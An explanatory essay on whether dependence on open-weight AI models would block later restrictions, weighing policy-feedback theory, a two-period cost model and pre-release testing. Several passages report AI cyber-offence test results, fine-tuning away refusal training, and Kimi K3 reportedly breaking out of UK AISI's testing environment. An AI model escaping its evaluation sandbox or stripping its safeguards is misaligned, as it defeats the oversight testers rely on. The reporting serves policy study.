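# Does reliance on open-weight AI models make it harder to restrict them later?

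## What open weights are and what the dependence argument claims

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor its use or withdraw the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight, as are most models from its Chinese rival DeepSeek and a few American models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Amazon's Ergo.

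The dependence argument is an objection to the view that open release is acceptable at the present level of capability and that governments should limit it once models become dangerous. According to the argument, businesses, researchers and government agencies will rely on open models by then, and they may be able to block a restriction. A restriction here means a rule that limits publishing, hosting, using or buying such models, and dependence means reliance that would be hard to end.

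### Weights, fine-tuning and self-hosting

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs very little by comparison, so a developer that publishes them gives the product of that spending to anyone with the hardware to run the model. But CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that many would-be users lack the computing power and data to do much with an open model.

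Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to do a particular job better. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Someone with the weights can also self-host the model, which means running it on their own or rented machines, and so avoid sending confidential data to the developer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Kimi K3 as a model that companies and governments could customise and run on their own systems.

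Much use of open-weight models falls between a closed service and full self-hosting. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service but told Reuters that American service providers run its Chinese-origin models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from Moonshot AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere's arrangement looks harder to undo than Airbnb's, because Anysphere would presumably have to repeat its own training on any new base model.

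People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. Most developers publish neither their training data nor their training code, and some, such as Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences. These differences matter a great deal for research but less for restricting the models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats the release of the weights as the critical point because the developer's control over the model ends there.

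### Why a published model cannot be recalled

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it can update safety filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. This period can be short. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test models for their governments, examined the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

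Once the files are public, sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take them down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also can no longer fix a flaw for everyone, because each user decides whether to install an update. Users can fine-tune away the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

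A law passed in 2028 could not recall a model published in 2026, but it could forbid the publication of later models, and there would be no technical obstacle to doing so. CSET's remark that an opened model "cannot later be closed" is true of Kimi K3, but it has no bearing on whether a government can stop the release of a successor. The dependence argument claims that governments will still be able to restrict future releases, but that people who have come to count on those releases will oppose the restrictions.

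The persistence of old copies weakens the dependence argument in one respect, because a firm that runs Kimi K3 could keep running it after a ban on new releases and would lose only the later versions. How much that would hurt depends on how fast an older model becomes uncompetitive. But persistence also makes delay more harmful, since a dangerous model does not become less capable with age, and a rule that arrives one release too late leaves that release in circulation. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

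### The "safe now, dangerous later" position

The dependence argument challenges the view, reasonable on its face, that one can favour opening today's models but oppose opening future ones that pose greater risks. CSET observed in a Biden-era overview that some people may hold this view. It quoted the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, which granted that open-sourcing had brought "substantial net benefits" for most software but argued that some highly capable models in the near future might be too risky to release. Bengio and colleagues likewise allow that, for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

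Another argument rests on uncertainty about the future. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. The "safe now, dangerous later" position addresses this dilemma by letting developers publish weights until models reach a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which a restriction begins to apply. Large AI companies have adopted similar voluntary policies, which commit them to specified safeguards if a model crosses a defined threshold. Zhang notes that the effectiveness of these policies remains largely untested.

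Tests on Kimi K3 partly support the position. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. But K3 did complete a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes a result from October 2026 that fits the position less well. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who argues that open release is safe has to explain how far below the threshold such a model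 is.

The position also requires a government that can act once models reach the threshold. Zhang reports that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised that limiting public releases of frontier models is one of the strongest safeguards available, yet no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to impose such limits. The dependence argument adds that the longer governments go without a mechanism, the more people will have a reason to prevent one.

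### Five things a restriction can target

"Restricting open models" can mean several different policies, and they would burden different people.

| Target | What a rule would do | What it would leave in place | Who would pay first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of new weights | Stop developers from publishing certain models | Every copy that users already have | Developers, and users waiting for the next version |
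| Hosting | Stop websites and cloud companies from distributing certain models or running them for customers | Private copies on users' own machines | Hosts, and firms without their own hardware |
| Commercial use | Stop businesses from building products on certain models | Research and private use | Firms whose products already contain them |
| Government purchasing | Stop agencies, and perhaps their contractors, from buying or using certain models | The private market | Agencies and contractors |
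| Models from a given country | Apply any of these limits according to origin | Comparable models from elsewhere | Firms that chose the foreign model for its price |

Recent American proposals mostly concern government purchasing and country of origin. In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, called for banning Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, and for removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak notes that a Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian systems. The Trump administration has considered a milder measure for commercial use, which would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

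None of these measures would stop anyone from publishing a dangerous model. The two chairmen want stronger American open-weight alternatives, so a ban like the one they propose could fully succeed and still leave more people relying on open models than before. So whether a government can keep Chinese models out of its own offices is fairly weak evidence of whether it could stop publication at home.

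### The argument step by step

1. Governments allow developers to publish open-weight models at present levels of capability.
2. Businesses, researchers and public agencies build on those models.
3. Ending this reliance becomes costly. Replacing one model with another takes money and time and may mean worse performance, which together make up the switching cost.
4. Those who would bear the cost organise. They become a constituency, a group with a shared stake in a policy and the means to defend it.
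5. When models become dangerous, restriction fails, or comes too late to stop developers from publishing one.
6. The plan to restrict later therefore undermines itself, since allowing release in the meantime creates the opposition to ending it.

The strong version of the dependence argument is that reliance on open-weight models will probably cause later attempts to restrict them to fail. A weaker version is that restrictions will probably come later and cover less than they otherwise would. The weaker version is easier to defend, and late or limited restrictions could still cause trouble if there is little time to act.

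How much time there is depends on how closely open models follow closed ones. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Other tests during 2026 gave longer lags. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and CAISI found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 across five fields.

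So a government that waits for a closed model to cross a threshold might have three to eight months before a downloadable model does the same. It could have somewhat longer if it learns of the capability before the closed model's release, since laboratories may reach a given score privately first, as Raschka notes. Legislatures seldom pass a contested law that quickly, so restriction could come too late even if no user of open models objected. A late or missing rule therefore does not by itself confirm the dependence argument, and its defenders have to show that reliance adds to the delay.

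Step 1 describes American policy fairly well. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the administration would exempt open models from its planned review of advanced AI, which was voluntary anyway. The evidence on step 2 consists of patchy adoption figures. The House investigation concluded that Chinese models had become widespread in the American economy but that the extent of their use was hard to track.

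Evidence that a model is popular is not enough to establish step 3, because a popular model can still be easy to replace. Airbnb says its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", which, if accurate, suggests it could drop Qwen without great difficulty. China's draft export controls of October 2026 and some developers' decisions to stop publishing weights are also relevant to this step, because they raise the question of what users do when the supply of new open models shrinks.

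Step 4 has at least one clear example. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance was urging Congress to preserve that access, citing lower AI costs across industry sectors. Some beneficiaries have therefore organised, but this does not show that they would win, or that they would take the same position after a serious attack with an open model. The dispute in Washington over Kimi K3 in July and August 2026 is a fuller test of their influence. Theories of policy feedback, in which a policy creates groups that then shape later policy, offer reasons to expect such groups to form.

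The evidence on step 5 is harder to interpret. Reuters' sources described the disclosure plan as a way to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. The dependence argument predicts fear of angering industry, but fear of angering Beijing and the administration's general dislike of AI regulation are separate influences. Reliance can also increase support for restrictions. Garbarino and Moolenaar want them partly because they think American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese technology. Earlier attempts to restrict open models in the United States and Europe help to separate these influences, as do cases in which governments restricted other technologies already in wide use.

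Step 6 holds only if governments cannot find a restriction that existing users would tolerate. They might, for instance, exempt models already released or in use (known as grandfathering). A firm satisfied with its current model would then have much less reason to oppose a rule on new models, but a firm that expects to need each new release would still have plenty of reason to oppose it.

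## The case that waiting makes later restriction harder

Writers on open-weight models usually present only one or two steps of the dependence argument. The political reasoning that connects the steps comes from older work on technology policy, welfare states, lobbying and economic reform. That work gives good reasons to expect restriction to become harder over time. Some of it also suggests that an early restriction would be hard to lift, which complicates the case against waiting.

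### Who makes which step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented an early version of the "safe now, dangerous later" position in slides (2017) that recommended "openness for now". He also listed preparations for changing course, including an ability to stop sharing science and algorithms. He evidently thought someone would have to create that ability. Defenders of the dependence argument worry that nobody will, or that years of openness will make it harder to create.

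Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that developers should keep some highly capable models closed at first and might open them later, once society had become more resilient and safety mechanisms had improved. They also stressed that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, as did the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *AIPGWG Mar 2024 Recommendations to NTIA on Open Models* (2024). But even if developers can't control published models, a government might still be able to stop the next release without much trouble.

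*What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, a bachelor's thesis by Reddel (2020), comes closer to a full statement of the argument. It applies path dependence, the tendency of past choices to constrain later ones, to openness in AI research, and gives three reasons to expect the field to drift toward openness. First, scientists and programmers like to share their work. Second, OpenAI met a backlash when it declined to release all of its GPT-2 language model at once, while a laboratory that becomes more open can expect praise. Third, nobody can retract what other people have already downloaded.

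Reddel compared the process to repeated draws from an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue. If red stands for openness, each red draw adds more red balls than the one before, while each blue draw adds just one ball of each colour, so red eventually takes over. Reddel's thesis then describes an imagined 2075 in which human-level AI is close and AI research is almost entirely open. People become alarmed and demand more secrecy, but researchers who grew up with openness resist, and the change may come too late.

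In that scenario, people resist a restriction and it fails, as the dependence argument predicts. But Reddel acknowledged that red is certain to take over the urn only if the draws go on forever, and that the bias toward openness might be tiny or might not exist. The people who resist in the scenario are also researchers defending a norm, not businesses with products to protect.

Sharma (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, argued in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives its models away so that other countries will come to rely on the chips, cloud services and training that surround them. A government that tries to correct this dependency late pays heavily. The US Congress first provided $1.9 billion for removing Chinese equipment from rural telecoms networks, then had to add $3 billion. Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* reported a similar fear in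 July 2026, that Silicon Valley will become dependent on cheap Chinese AI.

These worries are more about reliance on a foreign supplier than about open release itself. The dependence argument therefore has to combine Sharma's account of costly reliance with Reddel's account of resistance to closing, which neither author does.

### Control becomes costly as knowledge arrives

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a government could change a technology's course cheaply but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people have arranged so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

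Collingridge's argument resembles the "evidence dilemma" of Bengio and colleagues, but he adds that acting gets harder while the government waits for evidence. Whether that holds for open-weight models depends on what users build around a model and how much of it they would lose if they stopped using the model.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, studied this question with a mathematical model of competition between AI developers. A business adapts one developer's model in the first period and can switch to a newcomer's model in the second. While running its product, the business learns how the first model behaves, where it fails and how best to adjust it. This know-how makes the same model family cheaper to adapt next time, and the business would lose some of it by switching. Xu and colleagues call this learning-based lock-in. As a sign of how much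 adaptation already happens, they cite Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, though the count doesn't measure how many are used in products.

In their model, openness encourages use but also makes it easier for customers to leave. When a developer publishes tools and configurations, its customers can reuse some of them with a rival's AI model. Customers who can also carry over their experience are even harder to keep. Open release may therefore create little dependence, depending on how much of users' skill transfers to other models.

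This result is also hard to apply to restriction because a firm can be tied to Qwen without being tied to open weights. The dependence argument rests on how hard it would be to switch to the best alternative that a restriction would still allow, which might be a closed service, an older open-weight model, or a newer one below the capability threshold. A firm that sends its requests to a hosted copy of Qwen could switch easily. For a hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines, a closed service may not be acceptable at all.

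Sharma considers the dependence shallow at present, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is not yet tied to a Chinese one. The dependence would deepen if fine-tuned versions, software tools and trained engineers accumulated around Chinese model families faster than users could migrate. A closer link to hardware would have the same effect. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had the company's latest model running on the day it came out. But according to Sharma, moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so these steps are more a sign of intent than of lock-in.

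Collingridge advised favouring decisions that remain easy to correct. It is unclear how this applies to open weights. A release cannot be undone, which is a reason for caution, but a government can reverse a policy of allowing releases, at least on paper, and could try to keep that policy reversible by making sure users can switch to alternatives.

### Policies create people who defend them

High costs alone don't explain why a government would refuse to act against a serious danger. The political scientist Paul Pierson offered one explanation in "When Effect Becomes Cause" (1993), an article on policy feedback. He argued that policies give people resources and incentives, which change who takes part in later politics and what they want from it. A pension scheme, for instance, creates a large group of pensioners with a stake in keeping it. People also learn skills, make investments and buy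 things on the assumption that a policy will continue, and each of these choices makes changing the policy more painful.

The United States mostly leaves open-weight models alone, but inaction can produce the same feedback as an active policy. A company that buys servers and hires engineers to run models itself is counting on being able to download later versions too. Sharma similarly observes that countries depend more on the next release than on the weights they already hold.

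In a later article, "Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics" (2000), Pierson took from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions under which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive: high set-up costs, learning, gains from doing what others do, and expectations that adjust to whatever seems likely to prevail. All four plausibly apply to open-weight models. A bank that has paid to set up secure machines for running them wants to keep using those machines. Its staff get better at working with a model family. Shared tools improve as more programmers adopt that family, and a newcomer will usually pick the family that others seem likely to support.

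Pierson thought such effects were often stronger in politics than in markets, because politicians have short time horizons and people who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change. Short time horizons would be a serious obstacle to restricting open models, since a restriction would impose costs on identifiable firms this year to prevent a harm that might come after the next election or never.

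One increase in openness does not always lead to another. Xu and colleagues note that Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. A developer can evidently become less open for its own commercial reasons. Reliance can also make politicians want to end it, as the House investigation of Chinese models showed.

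Reddel borrowed a distinction from Scott Page, who studies complex systems, that helps separate the strong version of the dependence argument from the weaker one. History can affect the steps towards an outcome without affecting the outcome itself. Page's example was the settlement of North America in the nineteenth century. Settlers moved into neighbouring areas, so the map of settled land in any one year depended on the map of the year before, but the continent would have filled up whichever routes they took. Waiting could affect restriction in the same limited way, by changing when it comes and whom it exempts, but the strong version requires waiting to change whether an effective restriction ever comes.

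### Who would organise, and who would merely be annoyed

Pierson's account predicts that some groups will have a stake in open release. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) helps predict which of them would act to protect it. Olson, an economist, observed that when a policy would benefit a very large number of people slightly, most of them do not work for it, because each can enjoy the benefit without doing so. A small group whose members each have a large stake has less of this problem, because one member may gain so much that it would pay for all the lobbying itself.

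Restricting dangerous models would reduce risk for the whole public, while a much smaller number of companies would bear the costs. Olson would expect those companies to organise better than the public, because people can't tell whether a restriction has spared them from a future cyberattack and so have little reason to band together in support of it.

But Olson's reasoning is also a problem for the dependence argument, because most businesses that use open-weight models are numerous and save modest amounts, which makes them, like the public, less likely to organise. The companies that sell to them, such as chipmakers and cloud providers, are more likely to do so. According to Sharma, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions during the Kimi K3 dispute. Sharma also points out that Nvidia wants AI to spread to more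 countries so that it can sell chips. Opposition from a few suppliers could grow with their revenue even if none of their customers depended on open-weight models and all could switch to a closed one within a week. Companies that sell closed models are also few and well funded, and some of them would gain customers from a restriction, so the concentrated interests would not necessarily all oppose it.

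It is hard to tell from comments to the American government in 2024 whether release created a group's position. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms and information policy, asked for views on widely available model weights. In its *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked, on behalf of associations that said they represented AI's users as well as its developers, for at least 60 more days to comment. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* collected comments in defence of openness, including one from the Alliance for Trust in AI, which opposed restricting openness in what it considered the mistaken belief that this would reduce risk.

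These organisations had the means to speak for users. But a chamber of commerce would probably comment on any important rule for business, and the Open Source Initiative exists to promote open source. Better evidence for policy feedback would be a group that was indifferent to open weights, started using them, and then began to defend them.

The American law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry described a more deliberate way to build support in "Regulatory Entrepreneurship" (2017). Some companies whose business plans depend on changing the law start operating before it changes, often in a legal grey area. They grow quickly and enlist their customers as allies, until politicians face a popular service that is "too big to ban". The ride-hailing company Uber is the best-known case.

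A developer of open-weight models can gain users very fast because it gives the product away, and it may have a commercial motive to do so that is unrelated to regulation. In Xu and colleagues' model, when learning is strong enough, the first developer charges a low fee to build up experience that will help it keep its customers later. A future ban would then affect a large number of existing users.

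The comparison with Uber is weaker in other respects. Publishing weights is legal, so the developer does not need politicians to change anything. Uber could also message every rider in a city and ask them to complain to the mayor, whereas a company that publishes weights may not know who most of its users are. And a Chinese company would be an awkward leader of a campaign in Congress, so the hosts and trade associations would probably have to lead it.

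### Why firms may oppose a rule that would help them

Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik explained in "Resistance to Reform" (1991) how a majority can reject a reform that would benefit a majority. People judge a reform by how they expect it to affect them, and many cannot tell beforehand whether they will gain or lose.

An invented case illustrates their reasoning. Suppose that 100 firms vote on a restriction on open-weight models. It would make 55 of them better off by 3 units each, perhaps because they would suffer fewer cyberattacks, and 45 worse off by 1 unit each. Of the 55 winners, 45 know that they will win. The other 55 firms know only that 10 of them will win and 45 will lose, so each expects to gain (10 × 3 − 45 × 1) / 55, or about −0.27 units. These 55 uncertain firms all vote against the restriction and defeat it, even though it would have produced a net gain of 120 units and most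 firms would have been glad of it afterwards.

Waiting could increase the number of firms that do not know how a ban on open-weight models would affect them. A firm that has never used such a model can be fairly sure that a ban would affect it little. After a few years, the same firm may have bought software that contains one, as Cursor contains a Moonshot AI base model, and may have trouble working out what a ban would do to it. That uncertainty can lead the firm to oppose a restriction even if it does not depend heavily on open-weight models.

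This mechanism protects whichever rule is already in force. If a government restricted open-weight models today, lifting the restriction would be the reform with uncertain winners. Companies that sell closed models would have a reason to keep it, as Olson would expect, and businesses would have invested on the assumption that it would last, as Pierson would expect. So people who use these theories to argue that a late restriction would fail should also accept that an early one might never go away. The same inertia would make it harder for developers to open some models once they are safe, as Seger and colleagues hope they will.

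### A two-period example

The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how these considerations trade off. Open-weight models are safe in the first of two periods and may be dangerous in the second. The government learns whether they are dangerous when the second period begins.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Benefit of open models in the first period | 10 |
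| B2 | Benefit of open models in the second period, if they are safe | 20 |
| p | Chance that the later models are dangerous | 0.1 |
| L | Net loss if they are dangerous and stay open | 500 |
| q | Chance that a later restriction succeeds | varies |
| r | Chance that the government lifts an early restriction if models prove safe | 0.5 |

A government that waits collects B1 for certain. If the later models are safe, which has a chance of 1 − p, it also collects B2. If they are dangerous, it tries to restrict them and fails with a chance of 1 − q, in which case it suffers L. The expected value is therefore

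Waiting = B1 + (1 − p)B2 − p(1 − q)L

A government that restricts immediately gives up B1. It gets B2 only if the later models are safe and it lifts the restriction. If they are dangerous, the restriction is already in place and there is no loss.

Restricting now = (1 − p)rB2

Waiting is better when its value is the larger of the two, which after rearrangement gives

q > 1 − [B1 + (1 − p)(1 − r)B2] / (pL)

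The part in square brackets is the benefit lost by restricting early instead of waiting, if danger played no role. It is the first period's benefit plus the later benefit that would be lost if the government failed to lift a needless rule, which is 10 + 9 = 19 with the numbers above. The divisor pL is the expected loss from dangerous open models if nothing stops them, here 50. The critical value of q is therefore 1 − 19/50, or 0.62. A government should wait if it thinks a later restriction has a better than 62 per cent chance of success, and act now if it thinks the chance is lower.

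The critical q depends heavily on r. It rises to 0.80 if the government would certainly lift an unnecessary restriction (r = 1) and falls to 0.44 if it would never lift one (r = 0). Political inertia would tend to lower both q and r. Suppose that in a flexible political system q is 0.7 and r is 1. Acting now is then worth 18 and waiting is worth 13. In a more rigid system, where q is 0.5 and r is 0, acting now is worth 0 and waiting is worth 3. Waiting is the better choice in the rigid system, even though the later restriction is less likely to succeed there, because an early mistake would be permanent.

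The size of the possible loss matters even more. If r is again 0.5 and the loss is 190 or less, waiting is at least as good as acting, however small q is. If the loss is 5,000, the critical q rises to about 0.96, and few governments could promise a q that high. Much of the disagreement about open models probably comes from different estimates of p and L, and arguing about lobbying can't resolve those differences.

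### When the position undermines itself

According to the dependence argument, waiting itself lowers q because reliance builds up in the meantime, so a low q alone is not enough to support the argument. The "safe now, dangerous later" position undermines itself only if q would be above the critical value without this effect and is below it with the effect. In the example, where the critical value is 0.62 and restricting now is worth 9, the same fall of 0.2 in q can have three different consequences.

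| q without the effect of dependence | q with it | Value of waiting | Does dependence change the right choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Falls from 23 to 13 | No, waiting is still better |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Falls from 13 to 3 | Yes, acting now becomes better |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Falls from 3 to −7 | No, acting now was already better |

Dependence reduces the value of waiting by 10 in every row, but the position defeats itself only in the middle row. In the top row, its supporters can admit that reliance makes restriction harder and still be right to wait. In the bottom row, they would be wrong to wait even if nobody had come to rely on open models, perhaps because legislatures are slow or foreign developers are out of reach. The bottom row is a serious possibility, given how closely open-weight models follow closed ones.

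To show that reliance makes open-weight models harder to restrict, evidence of lobbying against restrictions needs to be combined with estimates of how likely restriction would be without the lobbying and how much of the lobbying comes from reliance.

### An early attempt can fail too

The calculation so far assumes that a government that tries to restrict open models now will succeed. Let s be the chance that an early attempt succeeds, and suppose that a failed attempt leaves the government in the same position as waiting. At q = 0.3, waiting is worth −7 and an early restriction is worth 9, so a successful attempt is worth 16 more than waiting. If s is 0.1, an attempt is worth only 1.6 more than waiting on average, before subtracting the money, time and political goodwill it uses.

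That gain could easily disappear, because a failed attempt might alert businesses to the threat and lead them to organise, making the later restriction less likely to succeed. In the example, a fall in q from 0.30 to about 0.26 after a failure would erase the whole gain of 1.6. A failed attempt could also help, for instance by leaving behind a draft law and officials who understand the subject. The example doesn't show which effect is larger.

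So advocates of early action need s to be reasonably high. It should be, if the strong version of the dependence argument is right, because businesses rely on open models less today than they will later. But s may be low for other reasons. The Trump administration's dislike of AI regulation, for instance, would make an early attempt harder whether or not anyone depended on open models. There is also less evidence of danger now than there may be later, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma and probably the largest obstacle to acting early.

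### What the example leaves out

One omission from the example is the cost of the transition. If a late restriction succeeds, users have to replace the models it takes away or do without the next version. Including this cost would have a small direct effect on the calculation. With q at 0.7, even a transition cost of 20, equal to the benefit of open models in the second period, would reduce the value of waiting by only 1.4, because the government incurs it only when models turn out to be dangerous and the restriction succeeds. The indirect effect is likely to be larger, since a high transition cost gives users a reason to fight the restriction and so lowers q.

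The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published a warning that depriving American companies and universities of Chinese open-source capabilities, which they can test and might use for their own security, could have drawbacks that become evident only during an incident. This counts against early restrictions as well as late ones. It also suggests that L is not fixed, because defenders use open models too.

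The example also assumes that an early restriction removes all the danger. A US ban on publishing models would not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing them. If an early restriction still left a 30 per cent chance that people could obtain a dangerous model from abroad, its value in the example would drop from 9 to −6, only slightly better than waiting when q = 0.3.

A later restriction might also succeed only in part, because it arrives late or covers only some models. The arithmetic stays the same if q is the share of the loss that the restriction would prevent. This reading of q is the natural way to represent the weaker version of the dependence argument.

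The example's most important simplification is that the government learns whether models are dangerous at no cost and at a fixed time, whatever it did in the first period. Economists who study regulation under uncertainty model learning more carefully, and their conclusions depend on how people learn. Joshua Gans (2024), in "How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption", showed that if regulators learn about harms by observing AI in use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. His case for speed is stronger when society can reverse the adoption.

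Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in "Regulating Transformative Technologies", found that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. In their model, some industries that adopt a new technology cannot abandon it if it proves harmful, which is a reason to limit how many adopt it before the risks are clearer. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

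Reversibility matters in both papers. If reliance on open-weight models makes their adoption hard to reverse, Gans's case for speed weakens and Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption strengthens. But in Acemoglu and Lensman's paper, the irreversibility comes from the technology and the industries that use it. The chance q in the two-period example also covers the case where a government knows a model is dangerous and could tell users to stop, but loses the vote. A government that allowed open release in order to learn from it would have to ask whether warnings were arriving faster than opposition to restriction was growing.

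## The case for waiting until there is evidence of danger

People who would wait for evidence before restricting open-weight models disagree about what evidence should be enough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants governments to act on the results of safety tests before release. In 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models and restrict them only if the risks it found justified doing so. The blogger Scott Alexander would wait for a warning incident, a limited harm that shows the danger before a much larger one occurs. Governments that act on test results can stop a model before anyone relies on it, but an incident can happen only after people have started using the model, so waiting for one allows more dependence to build up.

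### Acting on test results

Amodei published his statement in late July 2026, during the dispute over Kimi K3, after critics had accused Anthropic of wanting open-weight models banned to protect its business. He replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether anyone can download the weights makes no difference to that danger. His secondary fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He accepted that open weights may add to this risk, but he thought that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce it, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

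His remedy for misuse is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Whether open models are riskier would then "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

Much of the dependence argument would not apply to a testing law of this kind if the law were in force before the first dangerous model arrived. Users would lose little at first, because most current models would presumably pass or be exempt. When a model failed, no business would yet have built a product on it. Firms that relied on earlier models in the same family might still want the new one, but they would have to publicly defend releasing a model that had just failed a safety test, which is harder than opposing a rule against a hypothetical danger.

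Amodei did not specify what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards or limit who uses it. Users of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards, so its developer may have no remedy except to keep the weights private. Critics therefore suspect that his proposal is effectively a ban on open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to prohibit everything that makes open models good. A developer could also try to remove the dangerous ability. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, though the founder of a Chinese AI safety firm told them that no current method eliminates the risk.

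*Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum post written when Meta's Llama 2 was a leading open model, responded to this objection by proposing that nobody publish a model until evaluators had looked for new harms it might enable and society had protected itself against them. The author guessed that models would become dangerous faster than society could adapt, so the rule would amount to "a ban on open source AI with extra steps". If supporters of open source are right that dangerous capabilities will arrive slowly, the same rule would allow most releases. People with opposite forecasts could therefore support it, which may make it easier to pass than a ban.

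The post's author endorsed the proposal only about halfway, mainly because evaluators might miss harms. A few evaluators would have to anticipate what millions of users might do. A model could also pass its test and become dangerous months later, when people combined it with a newer closed model or a better fine-tuning method. Tests before release would therefore need a safety margin, and a wider margin would hold back more models that turn out to be harmless.

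Someone must also have the authority to act on a test's result. UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and the model broke out of UK AISI's testing environment, according to Ding and Anderson. But neither institute could order Moonshot, a Chinese company, to delay the release. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

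### Monitoring, and what became of it

NTIA gave its advice in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), a report that President Biden had requested in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The agency concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. It looked at marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as search engines. It recommended that the government collect evidence about capabilities and risks, compare it with thresholds, and then act if necessary, possibly by restricting access to weights.

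President Trump revoked Biden's order, the policy behind this advice, in January 2025, less than six months after the report came out. The order had also required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models but also gave CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, the job of evaluating advanced models for security risks, including Chinese ones.

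CAISI's later tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models are the kind of evidence-gathering that NTIA wanted. But the government still has no obligation to act on any test result, and in August 2026 the administration exempted open models even from its voluntary review.

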